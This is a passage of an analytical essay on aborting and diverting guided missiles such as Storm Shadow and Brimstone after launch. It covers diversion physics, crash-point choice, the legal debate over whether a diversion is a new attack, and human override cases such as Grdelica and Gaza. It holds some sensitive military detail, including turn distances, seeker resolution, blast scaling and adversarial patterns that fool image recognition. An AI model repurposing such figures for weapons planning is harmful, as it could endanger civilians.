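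**Protected person or object detected.** MBDA, Northrop Grumman and Mulholland do not describe any check for people or protected buildings. Mulholland lists urban environments and man-made structures among future tasks for Brimstone's software, but apparently as places to find targets. Security cameras already use software that picks out people in infrared images, so a crude version for missiles is technically possible. Some have also proposed software that recognises protective symbols such as the red cross. A missile with either function could react to something that planners did not know about, which is not possible with a stored picture or a zone.

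**Expected harm too high.** Here the computer would have to do more than detect people. It would need to estimate how many of them the explosion would kill or injure. A simple version adds up each person's risk:

H = Σ p(dᵢ)

In this formula, dᵢ is person i's distance from the expected explosion, and p is the chance of death or injury at that distance. Suppose the seeker detects four people close to the building, each with a one-in-two chance of being hurt, and ten further away, each with a one-in-ten chance. The expected number of casualties is 2 + 1 = 3. If planners had set a limit of two, the missile would abort.

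The calculation is easy, but its inputs are hard to obtain. The seeker would not detect people indoors, so planners would have to estimate how many there are. The limit would also have to reflect the strike's military value, which no camera can measure. Whether such a limit could replace a judgement about proportionality is both a legal and a technical question.

### How far a missile can turn aside

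Detecting civilians helps only if there is still time to do something about it. If a missile accelerates sideways at a constant rate a for a time t, it moves sideways by

d = ½at²

Assume a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration due to gravity, and a speed of 270 m/s.

| Time before impact | Distance still to fly | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 270 m | 10 m |
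| 3 seconds | 810 m | 90 m |
| 5 seconds | 1,350 m | 250 m |
| 10 seconds | 2,700 m | about 1,000 m |

The distance a missile can divert grows with the square of the time available, so even a short delay reduces it considerably. With five seconds remaining, a missile that responded instantly would move 250 m. If the computer and control fins take one second to respond, it moves 160 m. If a human operator takes three seconds, it moves only 40 m. This difference is the strongest technical argument for giving a computer the power to abort.

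The formula assumes that the missile reaches its full sideways acceleration at once, keeps its speed and is unaffected by wind or gravity. The figure of 20 m/s² is also an assumption, since a real missile's limit depends on its speed, height and weight. The formula treats the turn as a pure sideways shift, but the path is part of a circle. For a level turn at constant speed v, the exact expression is (v²/a)(1 − cos(at/v)). It gives 247 m after five seconds and 955 m after ten, so the simpler formula is good enough for the last few seconds.

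The direction of the diversion also affects how far from the target the missile lands. A missile diving at 30 degrees that shifts its path upwards by 90 m lands at least 180 m further on, because a shallow path meets the ground further away. Pulling up may be the quickest way to miss a target, so long as nobody lives beyond it.

How far a missile must divert depends on its warhead and where it explodes. The Ministry of Defence, in *Preventing civilian casualties and coordinating strike action* (2015), says Brimstone has a small blast radius and minimal effect outside the target area. Brimstone's warhead weighs about 6 kg, while Storm Shadow's weighs roughly 450 kg. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so Storm Shadow's blast should reach about four times as far, if warhead weight is a fair guide to explosive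 content. Fragments can fly further than the dangerous part of the blast.

Suppose a small warhead endangers people in the open within 30 m and a large one within 200 m. At the assumed acceleration, a missile needs 1.7 seconds to move 30 m and 4.5 seconds to move 200 m. A missile with a small warhead could turn as late as about 500 m from the target, while one with a large warhead would have to turn about 1.2 km out.

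Diverting a bunker-busting missile can also make its explosion more dangerous. FlightGlobal reports that hardened targets hit by Storm Shadow in 2003 often showed only an entrance hole, because the warhead had exploded inside. American Tomahawk missiles tended to ruin both their targets and the surrounding streets. If Storm Shadow misses its bunker and explodes in the open, there is no concrete to contain the blast.

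Storm Shadow may have less time to abort or divert than its seeker's maximum range suggests, because a camera that can make out a large building at 18 km cannot necessarily make out a person at that distance. CMANO-DB, a database for a military simulation game, lists the maximum range as 18.5 km, which is a rough estimate rather than an official figure. At 270 m/s, the missile would cover that distance in just over a minute.

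Suppose each pixel covers an angle of 0.2 thousandths of a radian. At 5 km, a pixel is 1 m wide on the target, so a person's shoulders fill about half of it. At 1 km, a pixel is 20 cm wide and the person begins to have a shape. The missile then has 3.7 seconds left and can move about 137 m sideways, which is ample for a small warhead but less than the 200 m assumed for a large one. A camera with half the angle per pixel would show the same detail at twice the distance, which doubles the time left and quadruples the sideways movement to nearly 550 m.

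### Where the missile ends up

After an abort, a Storm Shadow still has a large warhead, perhaps some fuel, and enough speed to do damage without exploding.

The great advantage of choosing a crash point before launch is that planners can examine the area and pick somewhere empty. But their information about it ages, just as their information about the target does, and the missile must still be able to reach it. At the same speed and acceleration as before, a missile needs about 15 seconds, or 4 km of flight, to reach a crash point 2 km to one side. It may have that long if the seeker's first comparison fails, but not if the problem appears only in the last seconds of the dive.

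Depending on the fuze, the warhead may explode at the crash point, leaving a crater and fragments, or the local population may be left with 450 kg of unexploded munition. MBDA lists airburst, impact and penetrating modes for Storm Shadow's warhead, but its datasheet does not specify what the fuze does after an abort.

The computer could instead choose a new crash point during the flight, such as a car park or a patch of wasteland within reach. This would solve the problem of the distant crash point, but the software would have to detect whether anyone was there, which fielded missiles do not appear able to do. A mistake would also be worse than an ordinary missed abort, because the missile would hit people who had never been near the target.

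Another option is for the missile to climb and destroy itself in midair. A Storm Shadow did something similar in an October 2002 test, though it did not explode in midair. According to FlightGlobal, a transmitter at an American test range drifted off its frequency, and the missile lost contact for more than four seconds. Under the trials' safety rules, this triggered a termination command, and the missile climbed, lost control and crashed. It was in effect a false abort, because the fault was in the range's equipment. The trials team kept the four-second limit for the next test because changing it would have taken weeks. The termination command was a safety measure for the trials, and nothing suggests that crews can send one in combat.

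If everything works, exploding the missile at height keeps most of the blast away from people and avoids leaving a complete warhead behind, but debris still falls to the ground. Fragments released 500 m up at 270 m/s take about ten seconds to fall and could travel 2.7 km, although air resistance would shorten that distance considerably. This method suits Brimstone better than a missile 26 times as heavy, and it is safer over a desert than over a suburb.

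Finally, the computer could switch off the fuze so that the missile hits without exploding. This is the only method that needs almost no time, and it may be the only one worth trying with one second left, when the missile can divert by just 10 m. A disarmed missile is still dangerous, because at 270 m/s a 1,300 kg missile carries about as much energy as 11 kg of TNT releases, concentrated on whatever it hits. It might kill people in one part of a building and spare those in the rest. For Brimstone, at about 450 m/s, the equivalent is a little over 1 kg.

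A missile that aborts without exploding also leaves its whole warhead for someone to find. Morey describes Storm Shadow as the first British weapon to meet the standard for insensitive munitions, which are less likely to explode by accident in a fire or an impact. That makes an unexploded warhead safer for the people living near it, but easier for an enemy to recover. In 2023, a Storm Shadow came down in a field in Russian-occupied Ukraine with its rear fuselage nearly intact and its warhead lying nearby. The War Zone could not tell whether it had malfunctioned or Russian forces had shot it down. A Russian official said the wreckage went to Moscow for study. Air forces therefore have a reason to want an aborted missile to explode, even where people on the ground would be safer if it did not.

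Wreckage may not reveal whether an abort took place. In March 2021, an Iraqi website published photographs of a Storm Shadow or SCALP lying south of Mosul, about 50 km from the area the RAF had struck that month. Binnie, in *MBDA cruise missile falls short in Iraq*, judged that it had apparently failed to reach its target. The Ministry of Defence had reported that its missiles struck their targets precisely. The missile may have malfunctioned, or its computer may have diverted it there, and the photographs cannot show which. An investigator would need the mission plan with the crash point marked on it, which only the air force that fired the missile has.

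## Whether diverting a missile is itself an attack

In CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal case study from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, a state fires a missile at a building it believes is a military objective. While the missile is in flight, the command centre learns that the building is a home with civilians inside and redirects the missile into a nearby empty car park. Article 57(2)(b) requires the state to stop the strike. But the missile still has to land somewhere, and the car park is a civilian object, which the state may not attack.

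The law treats every object that is not a military objective as civilian. In *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021), the Oxford lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem counts even an empty field as a civilian object. The prohibition on attacking civilian objects has no exception for worthless objects or good motives.

The proportionality rule also seems to forbid the diversion if anyone is near the car park, because hitting a car park brings no military advantage that could outweigh even one expected injury.

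Both prohibitions apply only to attacks, which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The legality of a diversion therefore depends largely on whether it is a new attack, part of the original attack, or not an attack.

### Continuing an attack or cancelling it

Michael Schmitt and Lt Col Matthew King argued in Just Security in February 2018 that a diversion continues the attack already under way, because the aircraft, the weapon and the people controlling it are the same, and the operator is guiding the weapon away from one point rather than attacking another. They add that if diversion were a separate attack on civilians, an operator who steered a missile from a large crowd towards a smaller one would commit a war crime. The law would then require more civilian deaths than necessary, contrary to its purpose.

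That last argument is a good reason to think diversion must sometimes be lawful, but it does not show that diversion continues the original attack. Schmitt and King also say that a diversion can fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, and it is hard to see how the same act can both continue an attack and cancel it.

Adil Haque replied the same day in Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic*. Haque agrees that sparing civilians this way should be lawful but thinks that "continuation" proves too much, and gives two cases to show this. In both, an operator fires at a lawful target with no civilians nearby. In the first, Distinction, the operator then learns that a beloved cultural leader is within range and redirects the missile at this civilian to demoralise the population. In the second, Proportionality, the operator redirects the missile at a more valuable military target,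 knowing that the civilian harm there will far exceed the military advantage.

Both diversions are plainly illegal, although the aircraft, weapon and crew are the same throughout and the operator has guided the missile away from a point. These facts alone therefore cannot make a diversion lawful. In Haque's view, a shift cold is justified because it sends the missile towards a point where it will do the least harm to civilians.

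Schmitt and King could answer that a continuing attack remains subject to the rules. They apply proportionality to some diversions, so they would presumably condemn the attack on the more valuable target. But if proportionality still applies, so does the ban on attacking civilian objects, which makes diverting the missile to the car park a problem again.

Haque proposes instead that a diversion made solely to avoid or minimise harm to civilians cancels the attack. The argument relies on the words "against the adversary". An operator who diverts a missile into a car park to save a family commits an act of violence, but not against the enemy, so the diversion is not a new attack and the car park is not the object of one. An operator who diverts a missile towards a cultural leader to weaken the enemy's war effort does begin a new attack. Haque compares the car park case to a pilot whose jet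 is critically damaged on the way to a target. If the pilot turns away and tries only to crash in the least populated area within reach, nobody would say that the pilot has attacked that area.

The law still limits where the operator may send the missile. Haque argues that the rules on proportionality and precautions also govern how an attack ends, because they concern its effects, which may come after it is over. The operator must therefore avoid or minimise harm at the new point of impact. That harm cannot be disproportionate, however, if the operator seeks no advantage, since the proportionality rule is meant to limit what people may do in pursuit of military advantage. But if the operator were seeking a political or economic advantage, any civilian harm would be disproportionate, because only a military advantage can be weighed against it.

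Haque admits to doubts about this because, if violence that does not target the adversary is never an attack, then firing a missile at civilians out of pure cruelty is not one either. Other rules forbid murder and cruel treatment, but they may protect only people who are "in the power" of the attacking force, and it is unclear whether that includes people it fires on from a distance. This is a real gap, but it concerns killers with no military aim, and one could close it without treating the car park as a target.

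### A cancellation that is also an attack

CCDCOE concludes that redirecting the missile both cancels the old attack and begins a new one. It rejects the idea that every use of force against people or objects is an attack, because the definition of attack requires violence against an adversary. It also rejects a test based on motive, because the definition does not mention a purpose to harm and attackers could too easily escape the rules by claiming good intentions. On its reading, anyone who consciously launches an act of violence knowing what it will do has at least met the definition. The state in the case study knew that the missile would hit the car park.

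The state therefore appears to have broken the ban on attacking civilian objects by doing what the duty to cancel required. CCDCOE accepts that the two rules conflict and suggests two ways to resolve this, a defence for the attacker or a narrower definition of civilian objects, but does not develop either.

A state that fired the missile would struggle to rely on either of the obvious defences, necessity and force majeure. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* discusses both in connection with drones that Russian jamming or false navigation signals apparently sent across the border in 2026. Necessity excuses a breach that was the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger, but not if the state contributed to that danger. Force majeure excuses a breach that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made unavoidable, but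 not if the state's own conduct helped to cause the event.

Narrowing the definition of civilian objects could solve the problem of the car park, but if bare ground no longer counted as civilian, farmers' fields would have less protection in every other attack. Haque gives a similar warning about narrow readings in general, and concedes that the conflict between the duties may be real. If it is, lawyers would have to decide which duty takes priority by looking at the moral reasons behind each.

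Van Benthem's 2021 article considers it an attack when a state takes control of an incoming missile and sends it back towards the enemy. Van Benthem argues that the rules on attacks need not then conflict with the defender's duty to protect its own civilians, because that duty requires only feasible precautions, and "feasible" can be interpreted to exclude measures that break other rules. The conflict is a real concern for attackers, Van Benthem notes, because the treaty does not qualify their duty to cancel in this way. Reading that qualification into the treaty would not help much. If diverting a missile from a home into a car park were unlawful and therefore not "feasible", the operator would have no duty to divert it, and it would hit the home.

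The courts have not settled whether an attack requires a hostile purpose. In the International Criminal Court's case against Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, Geoffrey Corn and other lawyers argued that some harmful military acts, such as an airdrop of food that lands on someone or damage to roads from manoeuvring vehicles, are not attacks. In a separate opinion in 2021, Judge Chile Eboe-Osuji wrote that purpose or motive does not define an attack. According to van Benthem, the appeals judges gave no unified view of the term. CCDCOE finds little support for the purpose test, but an argument based on the words "against the adversary" does not need the whole test. Haque can accept that an attacker need not want to cause harm and still say that the violence must be part of the fight against the enemy.

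The pilot of the damaged jet is a problem for CCDCOE's test, which seems to count the crash as an attack on whatever lies below because the pilot knows it will be violent and chooses where it happens. If CCDCOE replied that the pilot is no longer fighting the adversary, Haque could say the same of the operator. Haque's answer is therefore the most convincing for an operator who diverts only to save civilians, though it is less firmly established in law than CCDCOE's broad reading of "attack".

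### When every alternative has people nearby

Suppose a missile is flying towards an enemy headquarters, a lawful target, when a bus stops outside. The strike would now kill about 20 passengers, which would be excessive. The operator can divert the missile only to a market street, where about 12 people would die, or to a petrol station, where about four would.

Schmitt and King conclude that an attacker must divert a missile if the attacker has identified a point where the expected civilian harm is zero or significantly lower. The petrol station qualifies, so the operator must divert the missile there. If the best alternative would kill 18 people, it is doubtful whether the harm would be significantly lower. Schmitt and King would probably allow that diversion without requiring it. They do not explain what military advantage justifies the deaths at the petrol station, although a continuing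 attack would seem to need one.

On Haque's account, the operator must cancel the attack and do so in the way that causes the least harm, which means diverting the missile to the petrol station rather than the market. The four deaths are not disproportionate, because the operator seeks no advantage. The same reasoning would support a diversion that killed 18 people, but not one that killed 25, because choosing the latter would not minimise harm.

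If the missile is diverted, the air force may attack the headquarters again, which complicates the comparison. Suppose the second strike would kill three civilians. Diverting to the petrol station would still kill far fewer people in total, seven instead of 20. But if diversion killed 18 people at the alternative site, the total would be 21, one more than if the operator had let the missile continue. Haque raises this as a moral consideration, not a general objection to diversion. Planners who write instructions in advance could take it into account, though an operator with a few seconds left hardly could.

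CCDCOE does not discuss a case like this. On its reasoning, hitting the petrol station would be a new attack on a civilian object, and letting the missile continue would breach the duty to cancel the attack. Every option would then break a rule, and CCDCOE does not say which breach is worse. Its answer may describe the law accurately, but it gives the operator no reason to prefer four deaths to 20.

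### Diverting to save friendly troops

The disagreement matters more in practice when the people outside the headquarters are the attacker's own soldiers. Schmitt and King consider an operator who diverts a missile away from friendly troops into an area where it will probably kill civilians. They apply the proportionality rule afresh, weighing the soldiers' survival as the military advantage against the harm to civilians in the second area. They say protecting one's own forces has always ranked as an especially high military advantage, so the operator may sometimes divert even if more civilians than soldiers would die, as long as a reasonable commander could make that decision.

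Haque also wants proportionality to apply. Otherwise an operator could lawfully save a few soldiers on a routine mission by killing a great many civilians. But this is hard to explain on Haque's account, under which the first attack is over and no new one has begun. Haque answers that nobody may end an attack in a way that causes civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage of ending it. This test is almost the same as Schmitt and King's, but Haque reaches it by extending a rule about attacks to the way they end.

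CCDCOE's reasoning leads to a much stricter result, although its case study does not cover friendly troops. The diversion would be a new attack on a civilian area, which is unlawful however many soldiers it saves. There would be no conflict of duties either, because danger to friendly troops is not one of the grounds on which Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to stop. The operator would have to let the missile hit the soldiers or find a military objective to hit instead. Few armed forces would accept such a rule. But under Schmitt and King's test, civilians who were never near the target could be killed to save soldiers, and the attacker would decide how many. A state that relies on the test should at least have to show that there was no less populated place within reach.

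### Whose purpose counts

CCDCOE expects autonomous weapons to allow more time to redirect an attack, but in its case study, as in Haque's exchange with Schmitt and King, people make the decision. Neither CCDCOE nor these writers extend their arguments to an onboard abort.

Schmitt and King's account is the easiest to extend to autonomous diversion because the missile is still the same weapon from the same aircraft, though no personnel control it when it diverts. Haque's account is harder to extend because it depends on why the operator diverted the missile. A missile's computer has no purposes of its own, so if purpose matters, it has to be a person's.

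Van Benthem (2024), in *Responsible Deployments of Militarised AI*, writes that states agree that the law binds the parties to a conflict and not their weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise argues that distinction regulates how people use weapons, and that courts should judge commanders' decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The relevant purpose is therefore the one that someone acting for the attacking state had when making the decision.

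The missile's designers are poor candidates because they decide what the software can do perhaps ten years before the strike and know nothing about the headquarters or its surroundings. They may also have built the abort function for several reasons, such as protecting civilians, avoiding hits on friendly troops or meeting a customer's specification. Their choices matter more if they also write the rule for selecting a new point of impact.

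The commander has authority over the strike and usually legal responsibility for it, but may approve it without looking at the crash point. The mission planner's choice of the crash point and the conditions for aborting is much closer to what the operator does in a shift cold. It therefore makes most sense to start with the planner's purpose in choosing that point, as part of a plan the commander approved.

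Suppose planners set the crash point on a civilian television mast, so that a missile that fails to find the headquarters will at least hurt enemy morale. This is Haque's Distinction case, with the choice of target made before launch. The diversion would be an attack on the mast, even if the designer built the abort function to protect civilians and the commander never noticed that choice.

Haque's word "solely" is too strict here. An air force might choose a lake as its crash point because nobody lives there and because the enemy could not easily recover the wreckage. The second reason is a military benefit, so the planners would not be acting solely to protect civilians. But they would not intend the explosion in the lake to harm the enemy. A better test, also closer to Haque's own argument from the definition of attack, is whether anyone chose the new point of impact in order to harm the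 adversary there.

CCDCOE's objection that attackers could invent good motives is also weaker when planners choose the crash point in advance. An operator can claim afterwards to have been thinking of the civilians, but a mission plan records the crash point and when the missile was to go there. If the air force lets an investigator see the plan, a crash point in a disused quarry is fairly good evidence that the planners wanted to spare civilians.

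### Crash points chosen before launch and in flight

Planners who choose a crash point know, before the missile leaves the aircraft, exactly what it will hit if it aborts. On Schmitt and King's account, the crash point is then part of the attack, and planners should include it in their proportionality assessment. If the chance of an abort is q, the civilian harm they should expect is

H = (1 − q) × H(target) + q × H(crash point)

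If there is a one-in-ten chance of an abort, with two expected casualties at the target and five at the crash point, the total expected casualties are (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 5) = 2.3. The expected advantage falls because one missile in ten will not reach the headquarters. Under Haque's account, planners would also have to look for a crash point with fewer than five expected casualties.

CCDCOE's reasoning is hardest to accept when smoke causes the abort. The missile fails to recognise the headquarters and flies to an empty field, although no civilians have arrived and the strike is still lawful. Nobody had a duty to cancel the strike, so no conflict of duties excuses the state, and by CCDCOE's reasoning it has carried out a planned attack on a civilian object. The same reasoning would make the crash points of Storm Shadow-type missiles unlawful in many places, even where they protect civilians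 from missiles that cannot find their targets. CCDCOE does not draw this conclusion, and states that buy such missiles presumably do not accept it.

If the computer instead picks a new point during the flight, nobody has chosen that place. Recent arguments about jamming offer the nearest comparison, though they concern defenders. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the RAF's legal services, writes in Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026) that deflecting an incoming weapon without directing it at another target may be hard to call an attack. Maxime Nijs disagrees in Articles of War's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (2026), arguing that foreseeable physical harm is enough to make jamming an attack, even if the defender has no control over where a jammed drone falls. But Nijs also holds that people "direct" an attack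 only at what they purposefully select as its target. On this view, if a jammed drone hits a block of flats, the defender has attacked the drone, and the harm to the flats is incidental.

This distinction could favour careless planners if it were applied to a missile's own computer. Planners who survey a quarry and choose it have purposefully selected a civilian object, at least as a place to crash. If they let the computer choose instead, any harm would look incidental, even though the computer may have much less information about who is there. The comparison with jamming is also imperfect, because the defender has a lawful target in the enemy's drone, whereas an attacker whose missile diverts no longer has a lawful target to which the harm could be incidental. It would be better to say that planners who select a crash point are choosing where to end an attack rather than what to attack.

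Planners also remain responsible when they let software choose the crash point. Van Benthem argues that the ban on attacking civilians covers reckless attacks and perhaps negligent ones, so an attacker can breach it without intending to. Van Benthem imagines an autonomous weapon approaching a theatre marked with the word "children", as the theatre in Mariupol was when Russia bombed it in 2022. Whether the attacker has attacked a civilian object then depends on the standards in the weapon's software, including whether it detects the sign and how much risk of error it allows. By the same reasoning, an air force would be at least reckless if it knew that its missiles could not detect people and still let them choose crash points in a city.

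The rule in the software can also reveal a purpose. Suppose the computer gives each point x within reach a score and flies to the point with the lowest:

S(x) = H(x) − λM(x)

Suppose the software diverts the missile to the point x with the lowest score H(x) − λM(x), where H(x) is the expected number of civilian casualties at x, M(x) is the military value of whatever stands there, and λ is the weight the programmers give to military value. If λ is zero, the missile goes where the fewest civilian casualties are expected, which is as close as software can come to Haque's condition. Now suppose λ is 0.5 and the choice is between an empty yard, with 0.2 expected casualties and no military value, and a fuel depot, with one expected casualty and a military value of five. The yard scores 0.2 and the depot scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the missile hits the depot. The programmers have given it a second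 target, and the diversion is a new attack under the full rules of targeting. It may be lawful, but only if the depot is a military objective and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

An enemy could interfere with this choice. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, describes visual patterns that cause image-recognition software to misclassify images, often without looking odd to people. A pattern on the roof of a crowded warehouse might make the software classify it as open ground. Kwik proposes that responsibility for taking precautions should pass to whoever placed the pattern if the harm was foreseeable. An enemy who wanted only to hide the warehouse might not have foreseen that a missile would be diverted into it. In that case, the attacker would still be responsible for relying on software that was so easy to fool.

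Planners can avoid most of these disputes by choosing crash points carefully. Diverting a missile to an isolated military objective with no civilians nearby would be lawful on all three accounts. Diverting it to ground the attacker controls would probably be lawful too, because CCDCOE does not regard a state that brings a missile down on its own territory as attacking the adversary, though the state must still protect the people there. Neutral territory is never a safe choice. In discussing the Baltic drones, Just Security concludes that sending an armed drone into another state's airspace, even unintentionally, violates that state's sovereignty.

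## How well human override works after launch

Even when a diversion is clearly lawful, someone has to carry it out, often in well under a minute. A laser-guided weapon homes on laser light reflected from the target. The laser can be on the attacking aircraft, on another aircraft or with troops on the ground. To divert the weapon, the operator moves the laser spot off the target, for example into an empty field, and the weapon turns to follow it.

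According to Schmitt and King's article in Just Security, American crews and their partners used the "shift cold", steering a weapon away from its target after launch, in Afghanistan and against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The Israeli air force uses it too. Most discussion of the tactic concerns the Hellfire, a missile carried by Predator and Reaper drones, often with a warhead of less than 20 pounds (9 kg). Crews can also redirect some laser-guided bombs of 500 to 2,000 pounds, but bombs have no motor and generally turn less sharply than missiles.

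The operator also needs a live picture, free of cloud and sharp enough to show who is there. Someone has to know how important the target is and what is at the new point of impact. Schmitt and King describe the decision as relatively simple when a minor target lies in the middle of a desert and many civilians appear. It is harder when the target is important and the danger to civilians is small.

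### What American doctrine allowed

The fullest public instructions on post-launch abort are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-09.3*, the US manual on close air support (air strikes near friendly troops). The 2014 edition gives a typical flight time of less than 30 seconds and calls post-launch abort a last resort for rare cases. It also tells staff not to present it to decision makers as a viable way to reduce collateral damage.

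Under those instructions, most of the work comes before launch. The ground commander approves an abort point, either a specific place or a direction and distance from the target, and sets requirements for that point and for the ground between it and the target. The controller directing the aircraft passes this to the crew, along with the conditions for aborting, and the crew read it back. The crew may use the procedure only if the controller expressly approves it, because "silence is not consent". After launch, the controller need only give the aircraft's call sign and the word "abort".

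The manual names the Hellfire as a suitable weapon but advises against using the procedure with two laser-guided bombs, the Paveway II and the GBU-54. Schmitt and King list both bombs among the weapons that crews can redirect. Both accounts can be true if crews can redirect the bombs, but seldom far enough or soon enough to justify the risk.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise caution because the manoeuvre is difficult and the new point of impact may be dangerous. Another reason for caution is that the military's method for estimating collateral damage leaves out "unknown transients", people who happen to pass through. A commander who hears that the crew can always divert the missile may approve a strike beside a busy road that he or she would otherwise have refused.

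These instructions may have changed. *Less Is More* (Brady 2021), an article by an American squadron commander, mentions a 2019 edition of the manual. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, still includes the manual among current publications, but these are available online only to holders of a defence identity card. The 2014 wording is therefore good evidence of how the US military regarded the procedure when Schmitt and King wrote, but weaker evidence of its rules today.

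### Where the seconds go

Suppose civilians approach the enemy headquarters while a small missile is in flight. The operator has to see them, recognise them as civilians, judge whether the strike has become unlawful, obtain authority if necessary, and steer the missile away. The times below are assumptions, chosen to show how the delays add up.

| Step | Abort approved in advance | Operator must ask a commander |
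|---|---|---|
| Seeing the people | 1 second | 1 second |
| Recognising them as civilians | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Judging the harm | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Obtaining authority | 0 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Delay on the data link | 1 second | 1 second |
| Steering 30 m aside | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Total | 8 seconds | 18 seconds |

A heavy bomb takes longer to divert. If it has to move 200 m and can accelerate sideways at only 10 m/s², steering alone takes √(2 × 200/10), or 6.3 seconds, which raises the totals to about 12 and 22 seconds.

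Schmitt and King point out that a long flight gives civilians more time to wander in, but also gives the operator more time to react. A simple model shows how these effects balance. If groups of civilians arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and the operator needs T seconds, the expected number of groups arriving too late is

N = λT

N does not depend on flight time, provided that the flight lasts longer than T. With one arrival every ten minutes on average, N is 8/600, or 0.013, for the operator with advance approval, and 0.03 for the one who has to ask. Without override, it would be 0.05 for a 30-second flight and 0.1 for a 60-second one. On these assumptions, a longer flight produces more diversions but no more unavoidable deaths, and a second saved in obtaining authority reduces N as much as a second saved at any other step.

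Authority is also the step that armed forces can shorten most easily, by delegating it. In a 2016 passage that Schmitt and King quote, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* cites aircrews who have redirected munitions when civilians unexpectedly appeared. Under the manual, subordinates generally may not cancel an attack against specific orders merely because they disagree with the commander about proportionality, but subordinate commanders are expected to report new information promptly or, in appropriate circumstances, to cancel the attack. A drone operator who sees a bus pull up has new information, whereas one who thinks the commander accepted too many casualties from the start only disagrees. During a 30-second flight, the operator has little time to work out which is the case.

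### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia as a five-carriage passenger train was crossing it. Two guided bombs hit the train, killing at least ten people and injuring at least 15. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal (ICTY) examined the strike in its report on the campaign.

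General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said that the pilot had launched from many miles away and was watching the aim point on a screen about five inches across. Clark said the pilot saw a flash of movement with less than a second to go, too late to divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who submitted a technical report, questioned the speed of the video that NATO had released and argued that the crew had considerably longer. Wenz also believed that the aircraft was a two-seat F-15E, in which a weapons officer controls the bombs, and that this officer had hit the train on purpose.

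The committee rejected that last claim. In the footage, the crosshairs stay on the bridge, and the train comes into view only while the bomb is falling. The committee thought that even on Wenz's estimate, the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. It considered the number of crew irrelevant, since either a pilot or a weapons officer would have been in a fast aircraft and probably busy with several tasks. It dismissed this point too quickly, because a weapons officer who is not flying the aircraft has more attention to spare for the screen.

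At an assumed sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², a bomb moves 5 m in one second, so nobody could have saved the train if the crew had only one second, as in Clark's account. If the crew had seven seconds and took three to notice and decide, they could have moved the bomb 80 m, which is more than the bridge's estimated length of 50 m. If they took five, they could have moved it only 20 m.

The crew had time to think before releasing the second bomb, and could have waited for a clear view. Clark said that the pilot knew the first bomb had hit the train, but still had a bridge to destroy, and so aimed at the far end. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the second bomb approached, and the train had slid forward into its path. Committee members disagreed about whether there was an element of recklessness, but agreed not to recommend an investigation of either bomb. That decision was about a criminal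 investigation, so it does not establish that the crew took every feasible precaution. Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) said that the attack appeared to have violated Article 57.

Two days later, NATO aircraft bombed refugees on the roads near Djakovica in Kosovo, killing roughly 70 to 75 people. From 15,000 feet the vehicles looked military to the naked eye, although NATO later said that they looked like tractors in the cockpit video. The case shows that more accurate imagery does not help if the crew rely on their eyesight instead. According to the ICTY committee's reconstruction, someone expressed doubt about the convoy at about 12:40, and an order at around 13:00 suspended attacks until the target could be verified. That delay of about twenty minutes was short enough to prevent further strikes, but would be too long to divert a bomb already falling.

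### Diversions over Gaza

Most published examples of successful diversion come from the Israeli military, which has an interest in showing them. Ynet News' *IDF releases footage* reproduces a military statement about a strike on a member of Hamas's armed wing. The military said that after launch it identified a gathering of civilians near the target and steered the munition away, because it could not cancel a munition in flight. The statement does not give the time available, the number of civilians or the place where the munition landed.

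A video from July 2014 appears to show a similar diversion. *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact* (2014), a story from the conservative American outlet TheBlaze, quotes "we will wait for the last second" from the recording. Waiting gives the operator a better idea of where the civilians are going, but it reduces how far the missile can still be diverted, which is why American doctrine required a very early decision.

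In the same month, Israel struck the home of the Kaware family in Khan Younis, killing eight of them. The military said that a Hamas commander used the house as a headquarters and that it had warned the family. According to BuzzFeed News' *Israel Says Death Of Eight Members Of The Kaware Family*, an officer said that military footage showed the family leaving and that the military believed the house was empty. A senior air force officer told the newspaper Haaretz, as reported by HuffPost Canada (2014), that the family was then visible running back into the house but "there was no way to divert the missile". If that account is right, people saw and understood the danger, and the override failed only because the missile could not be diverted. Outsiders could not check this because the military had not released the footage, although it had published videos of other strikes.

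Israel Hayom's *Israel did everything possible to avoid civilian casualties in Gaza* (2021) reports that the military fired five of its most valuable missiles, then diverted them all when it learned that combatants might not be at the target. A missile's seeker could hardly have detected this, especially if the people there were indoors. An operator with a link to headquarters can act on an informer's message or an intercepted phone call as well as on the camera image.

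None of these accounts records how often operators tried to divert a missile and failed, or didn't notice that they should. Military videos of successful diversions show that the tactic can work, but not how often it works.

### People who watch machines

Clark's pilot was staring at almost the exact spot where the train appeared. Experiments suggest that people often miss things they are looking at. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans, and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it. A train on a railway bridge is less unexpected than a gorilla in a lung scan, and a crew told to watch for trains would probably do better.

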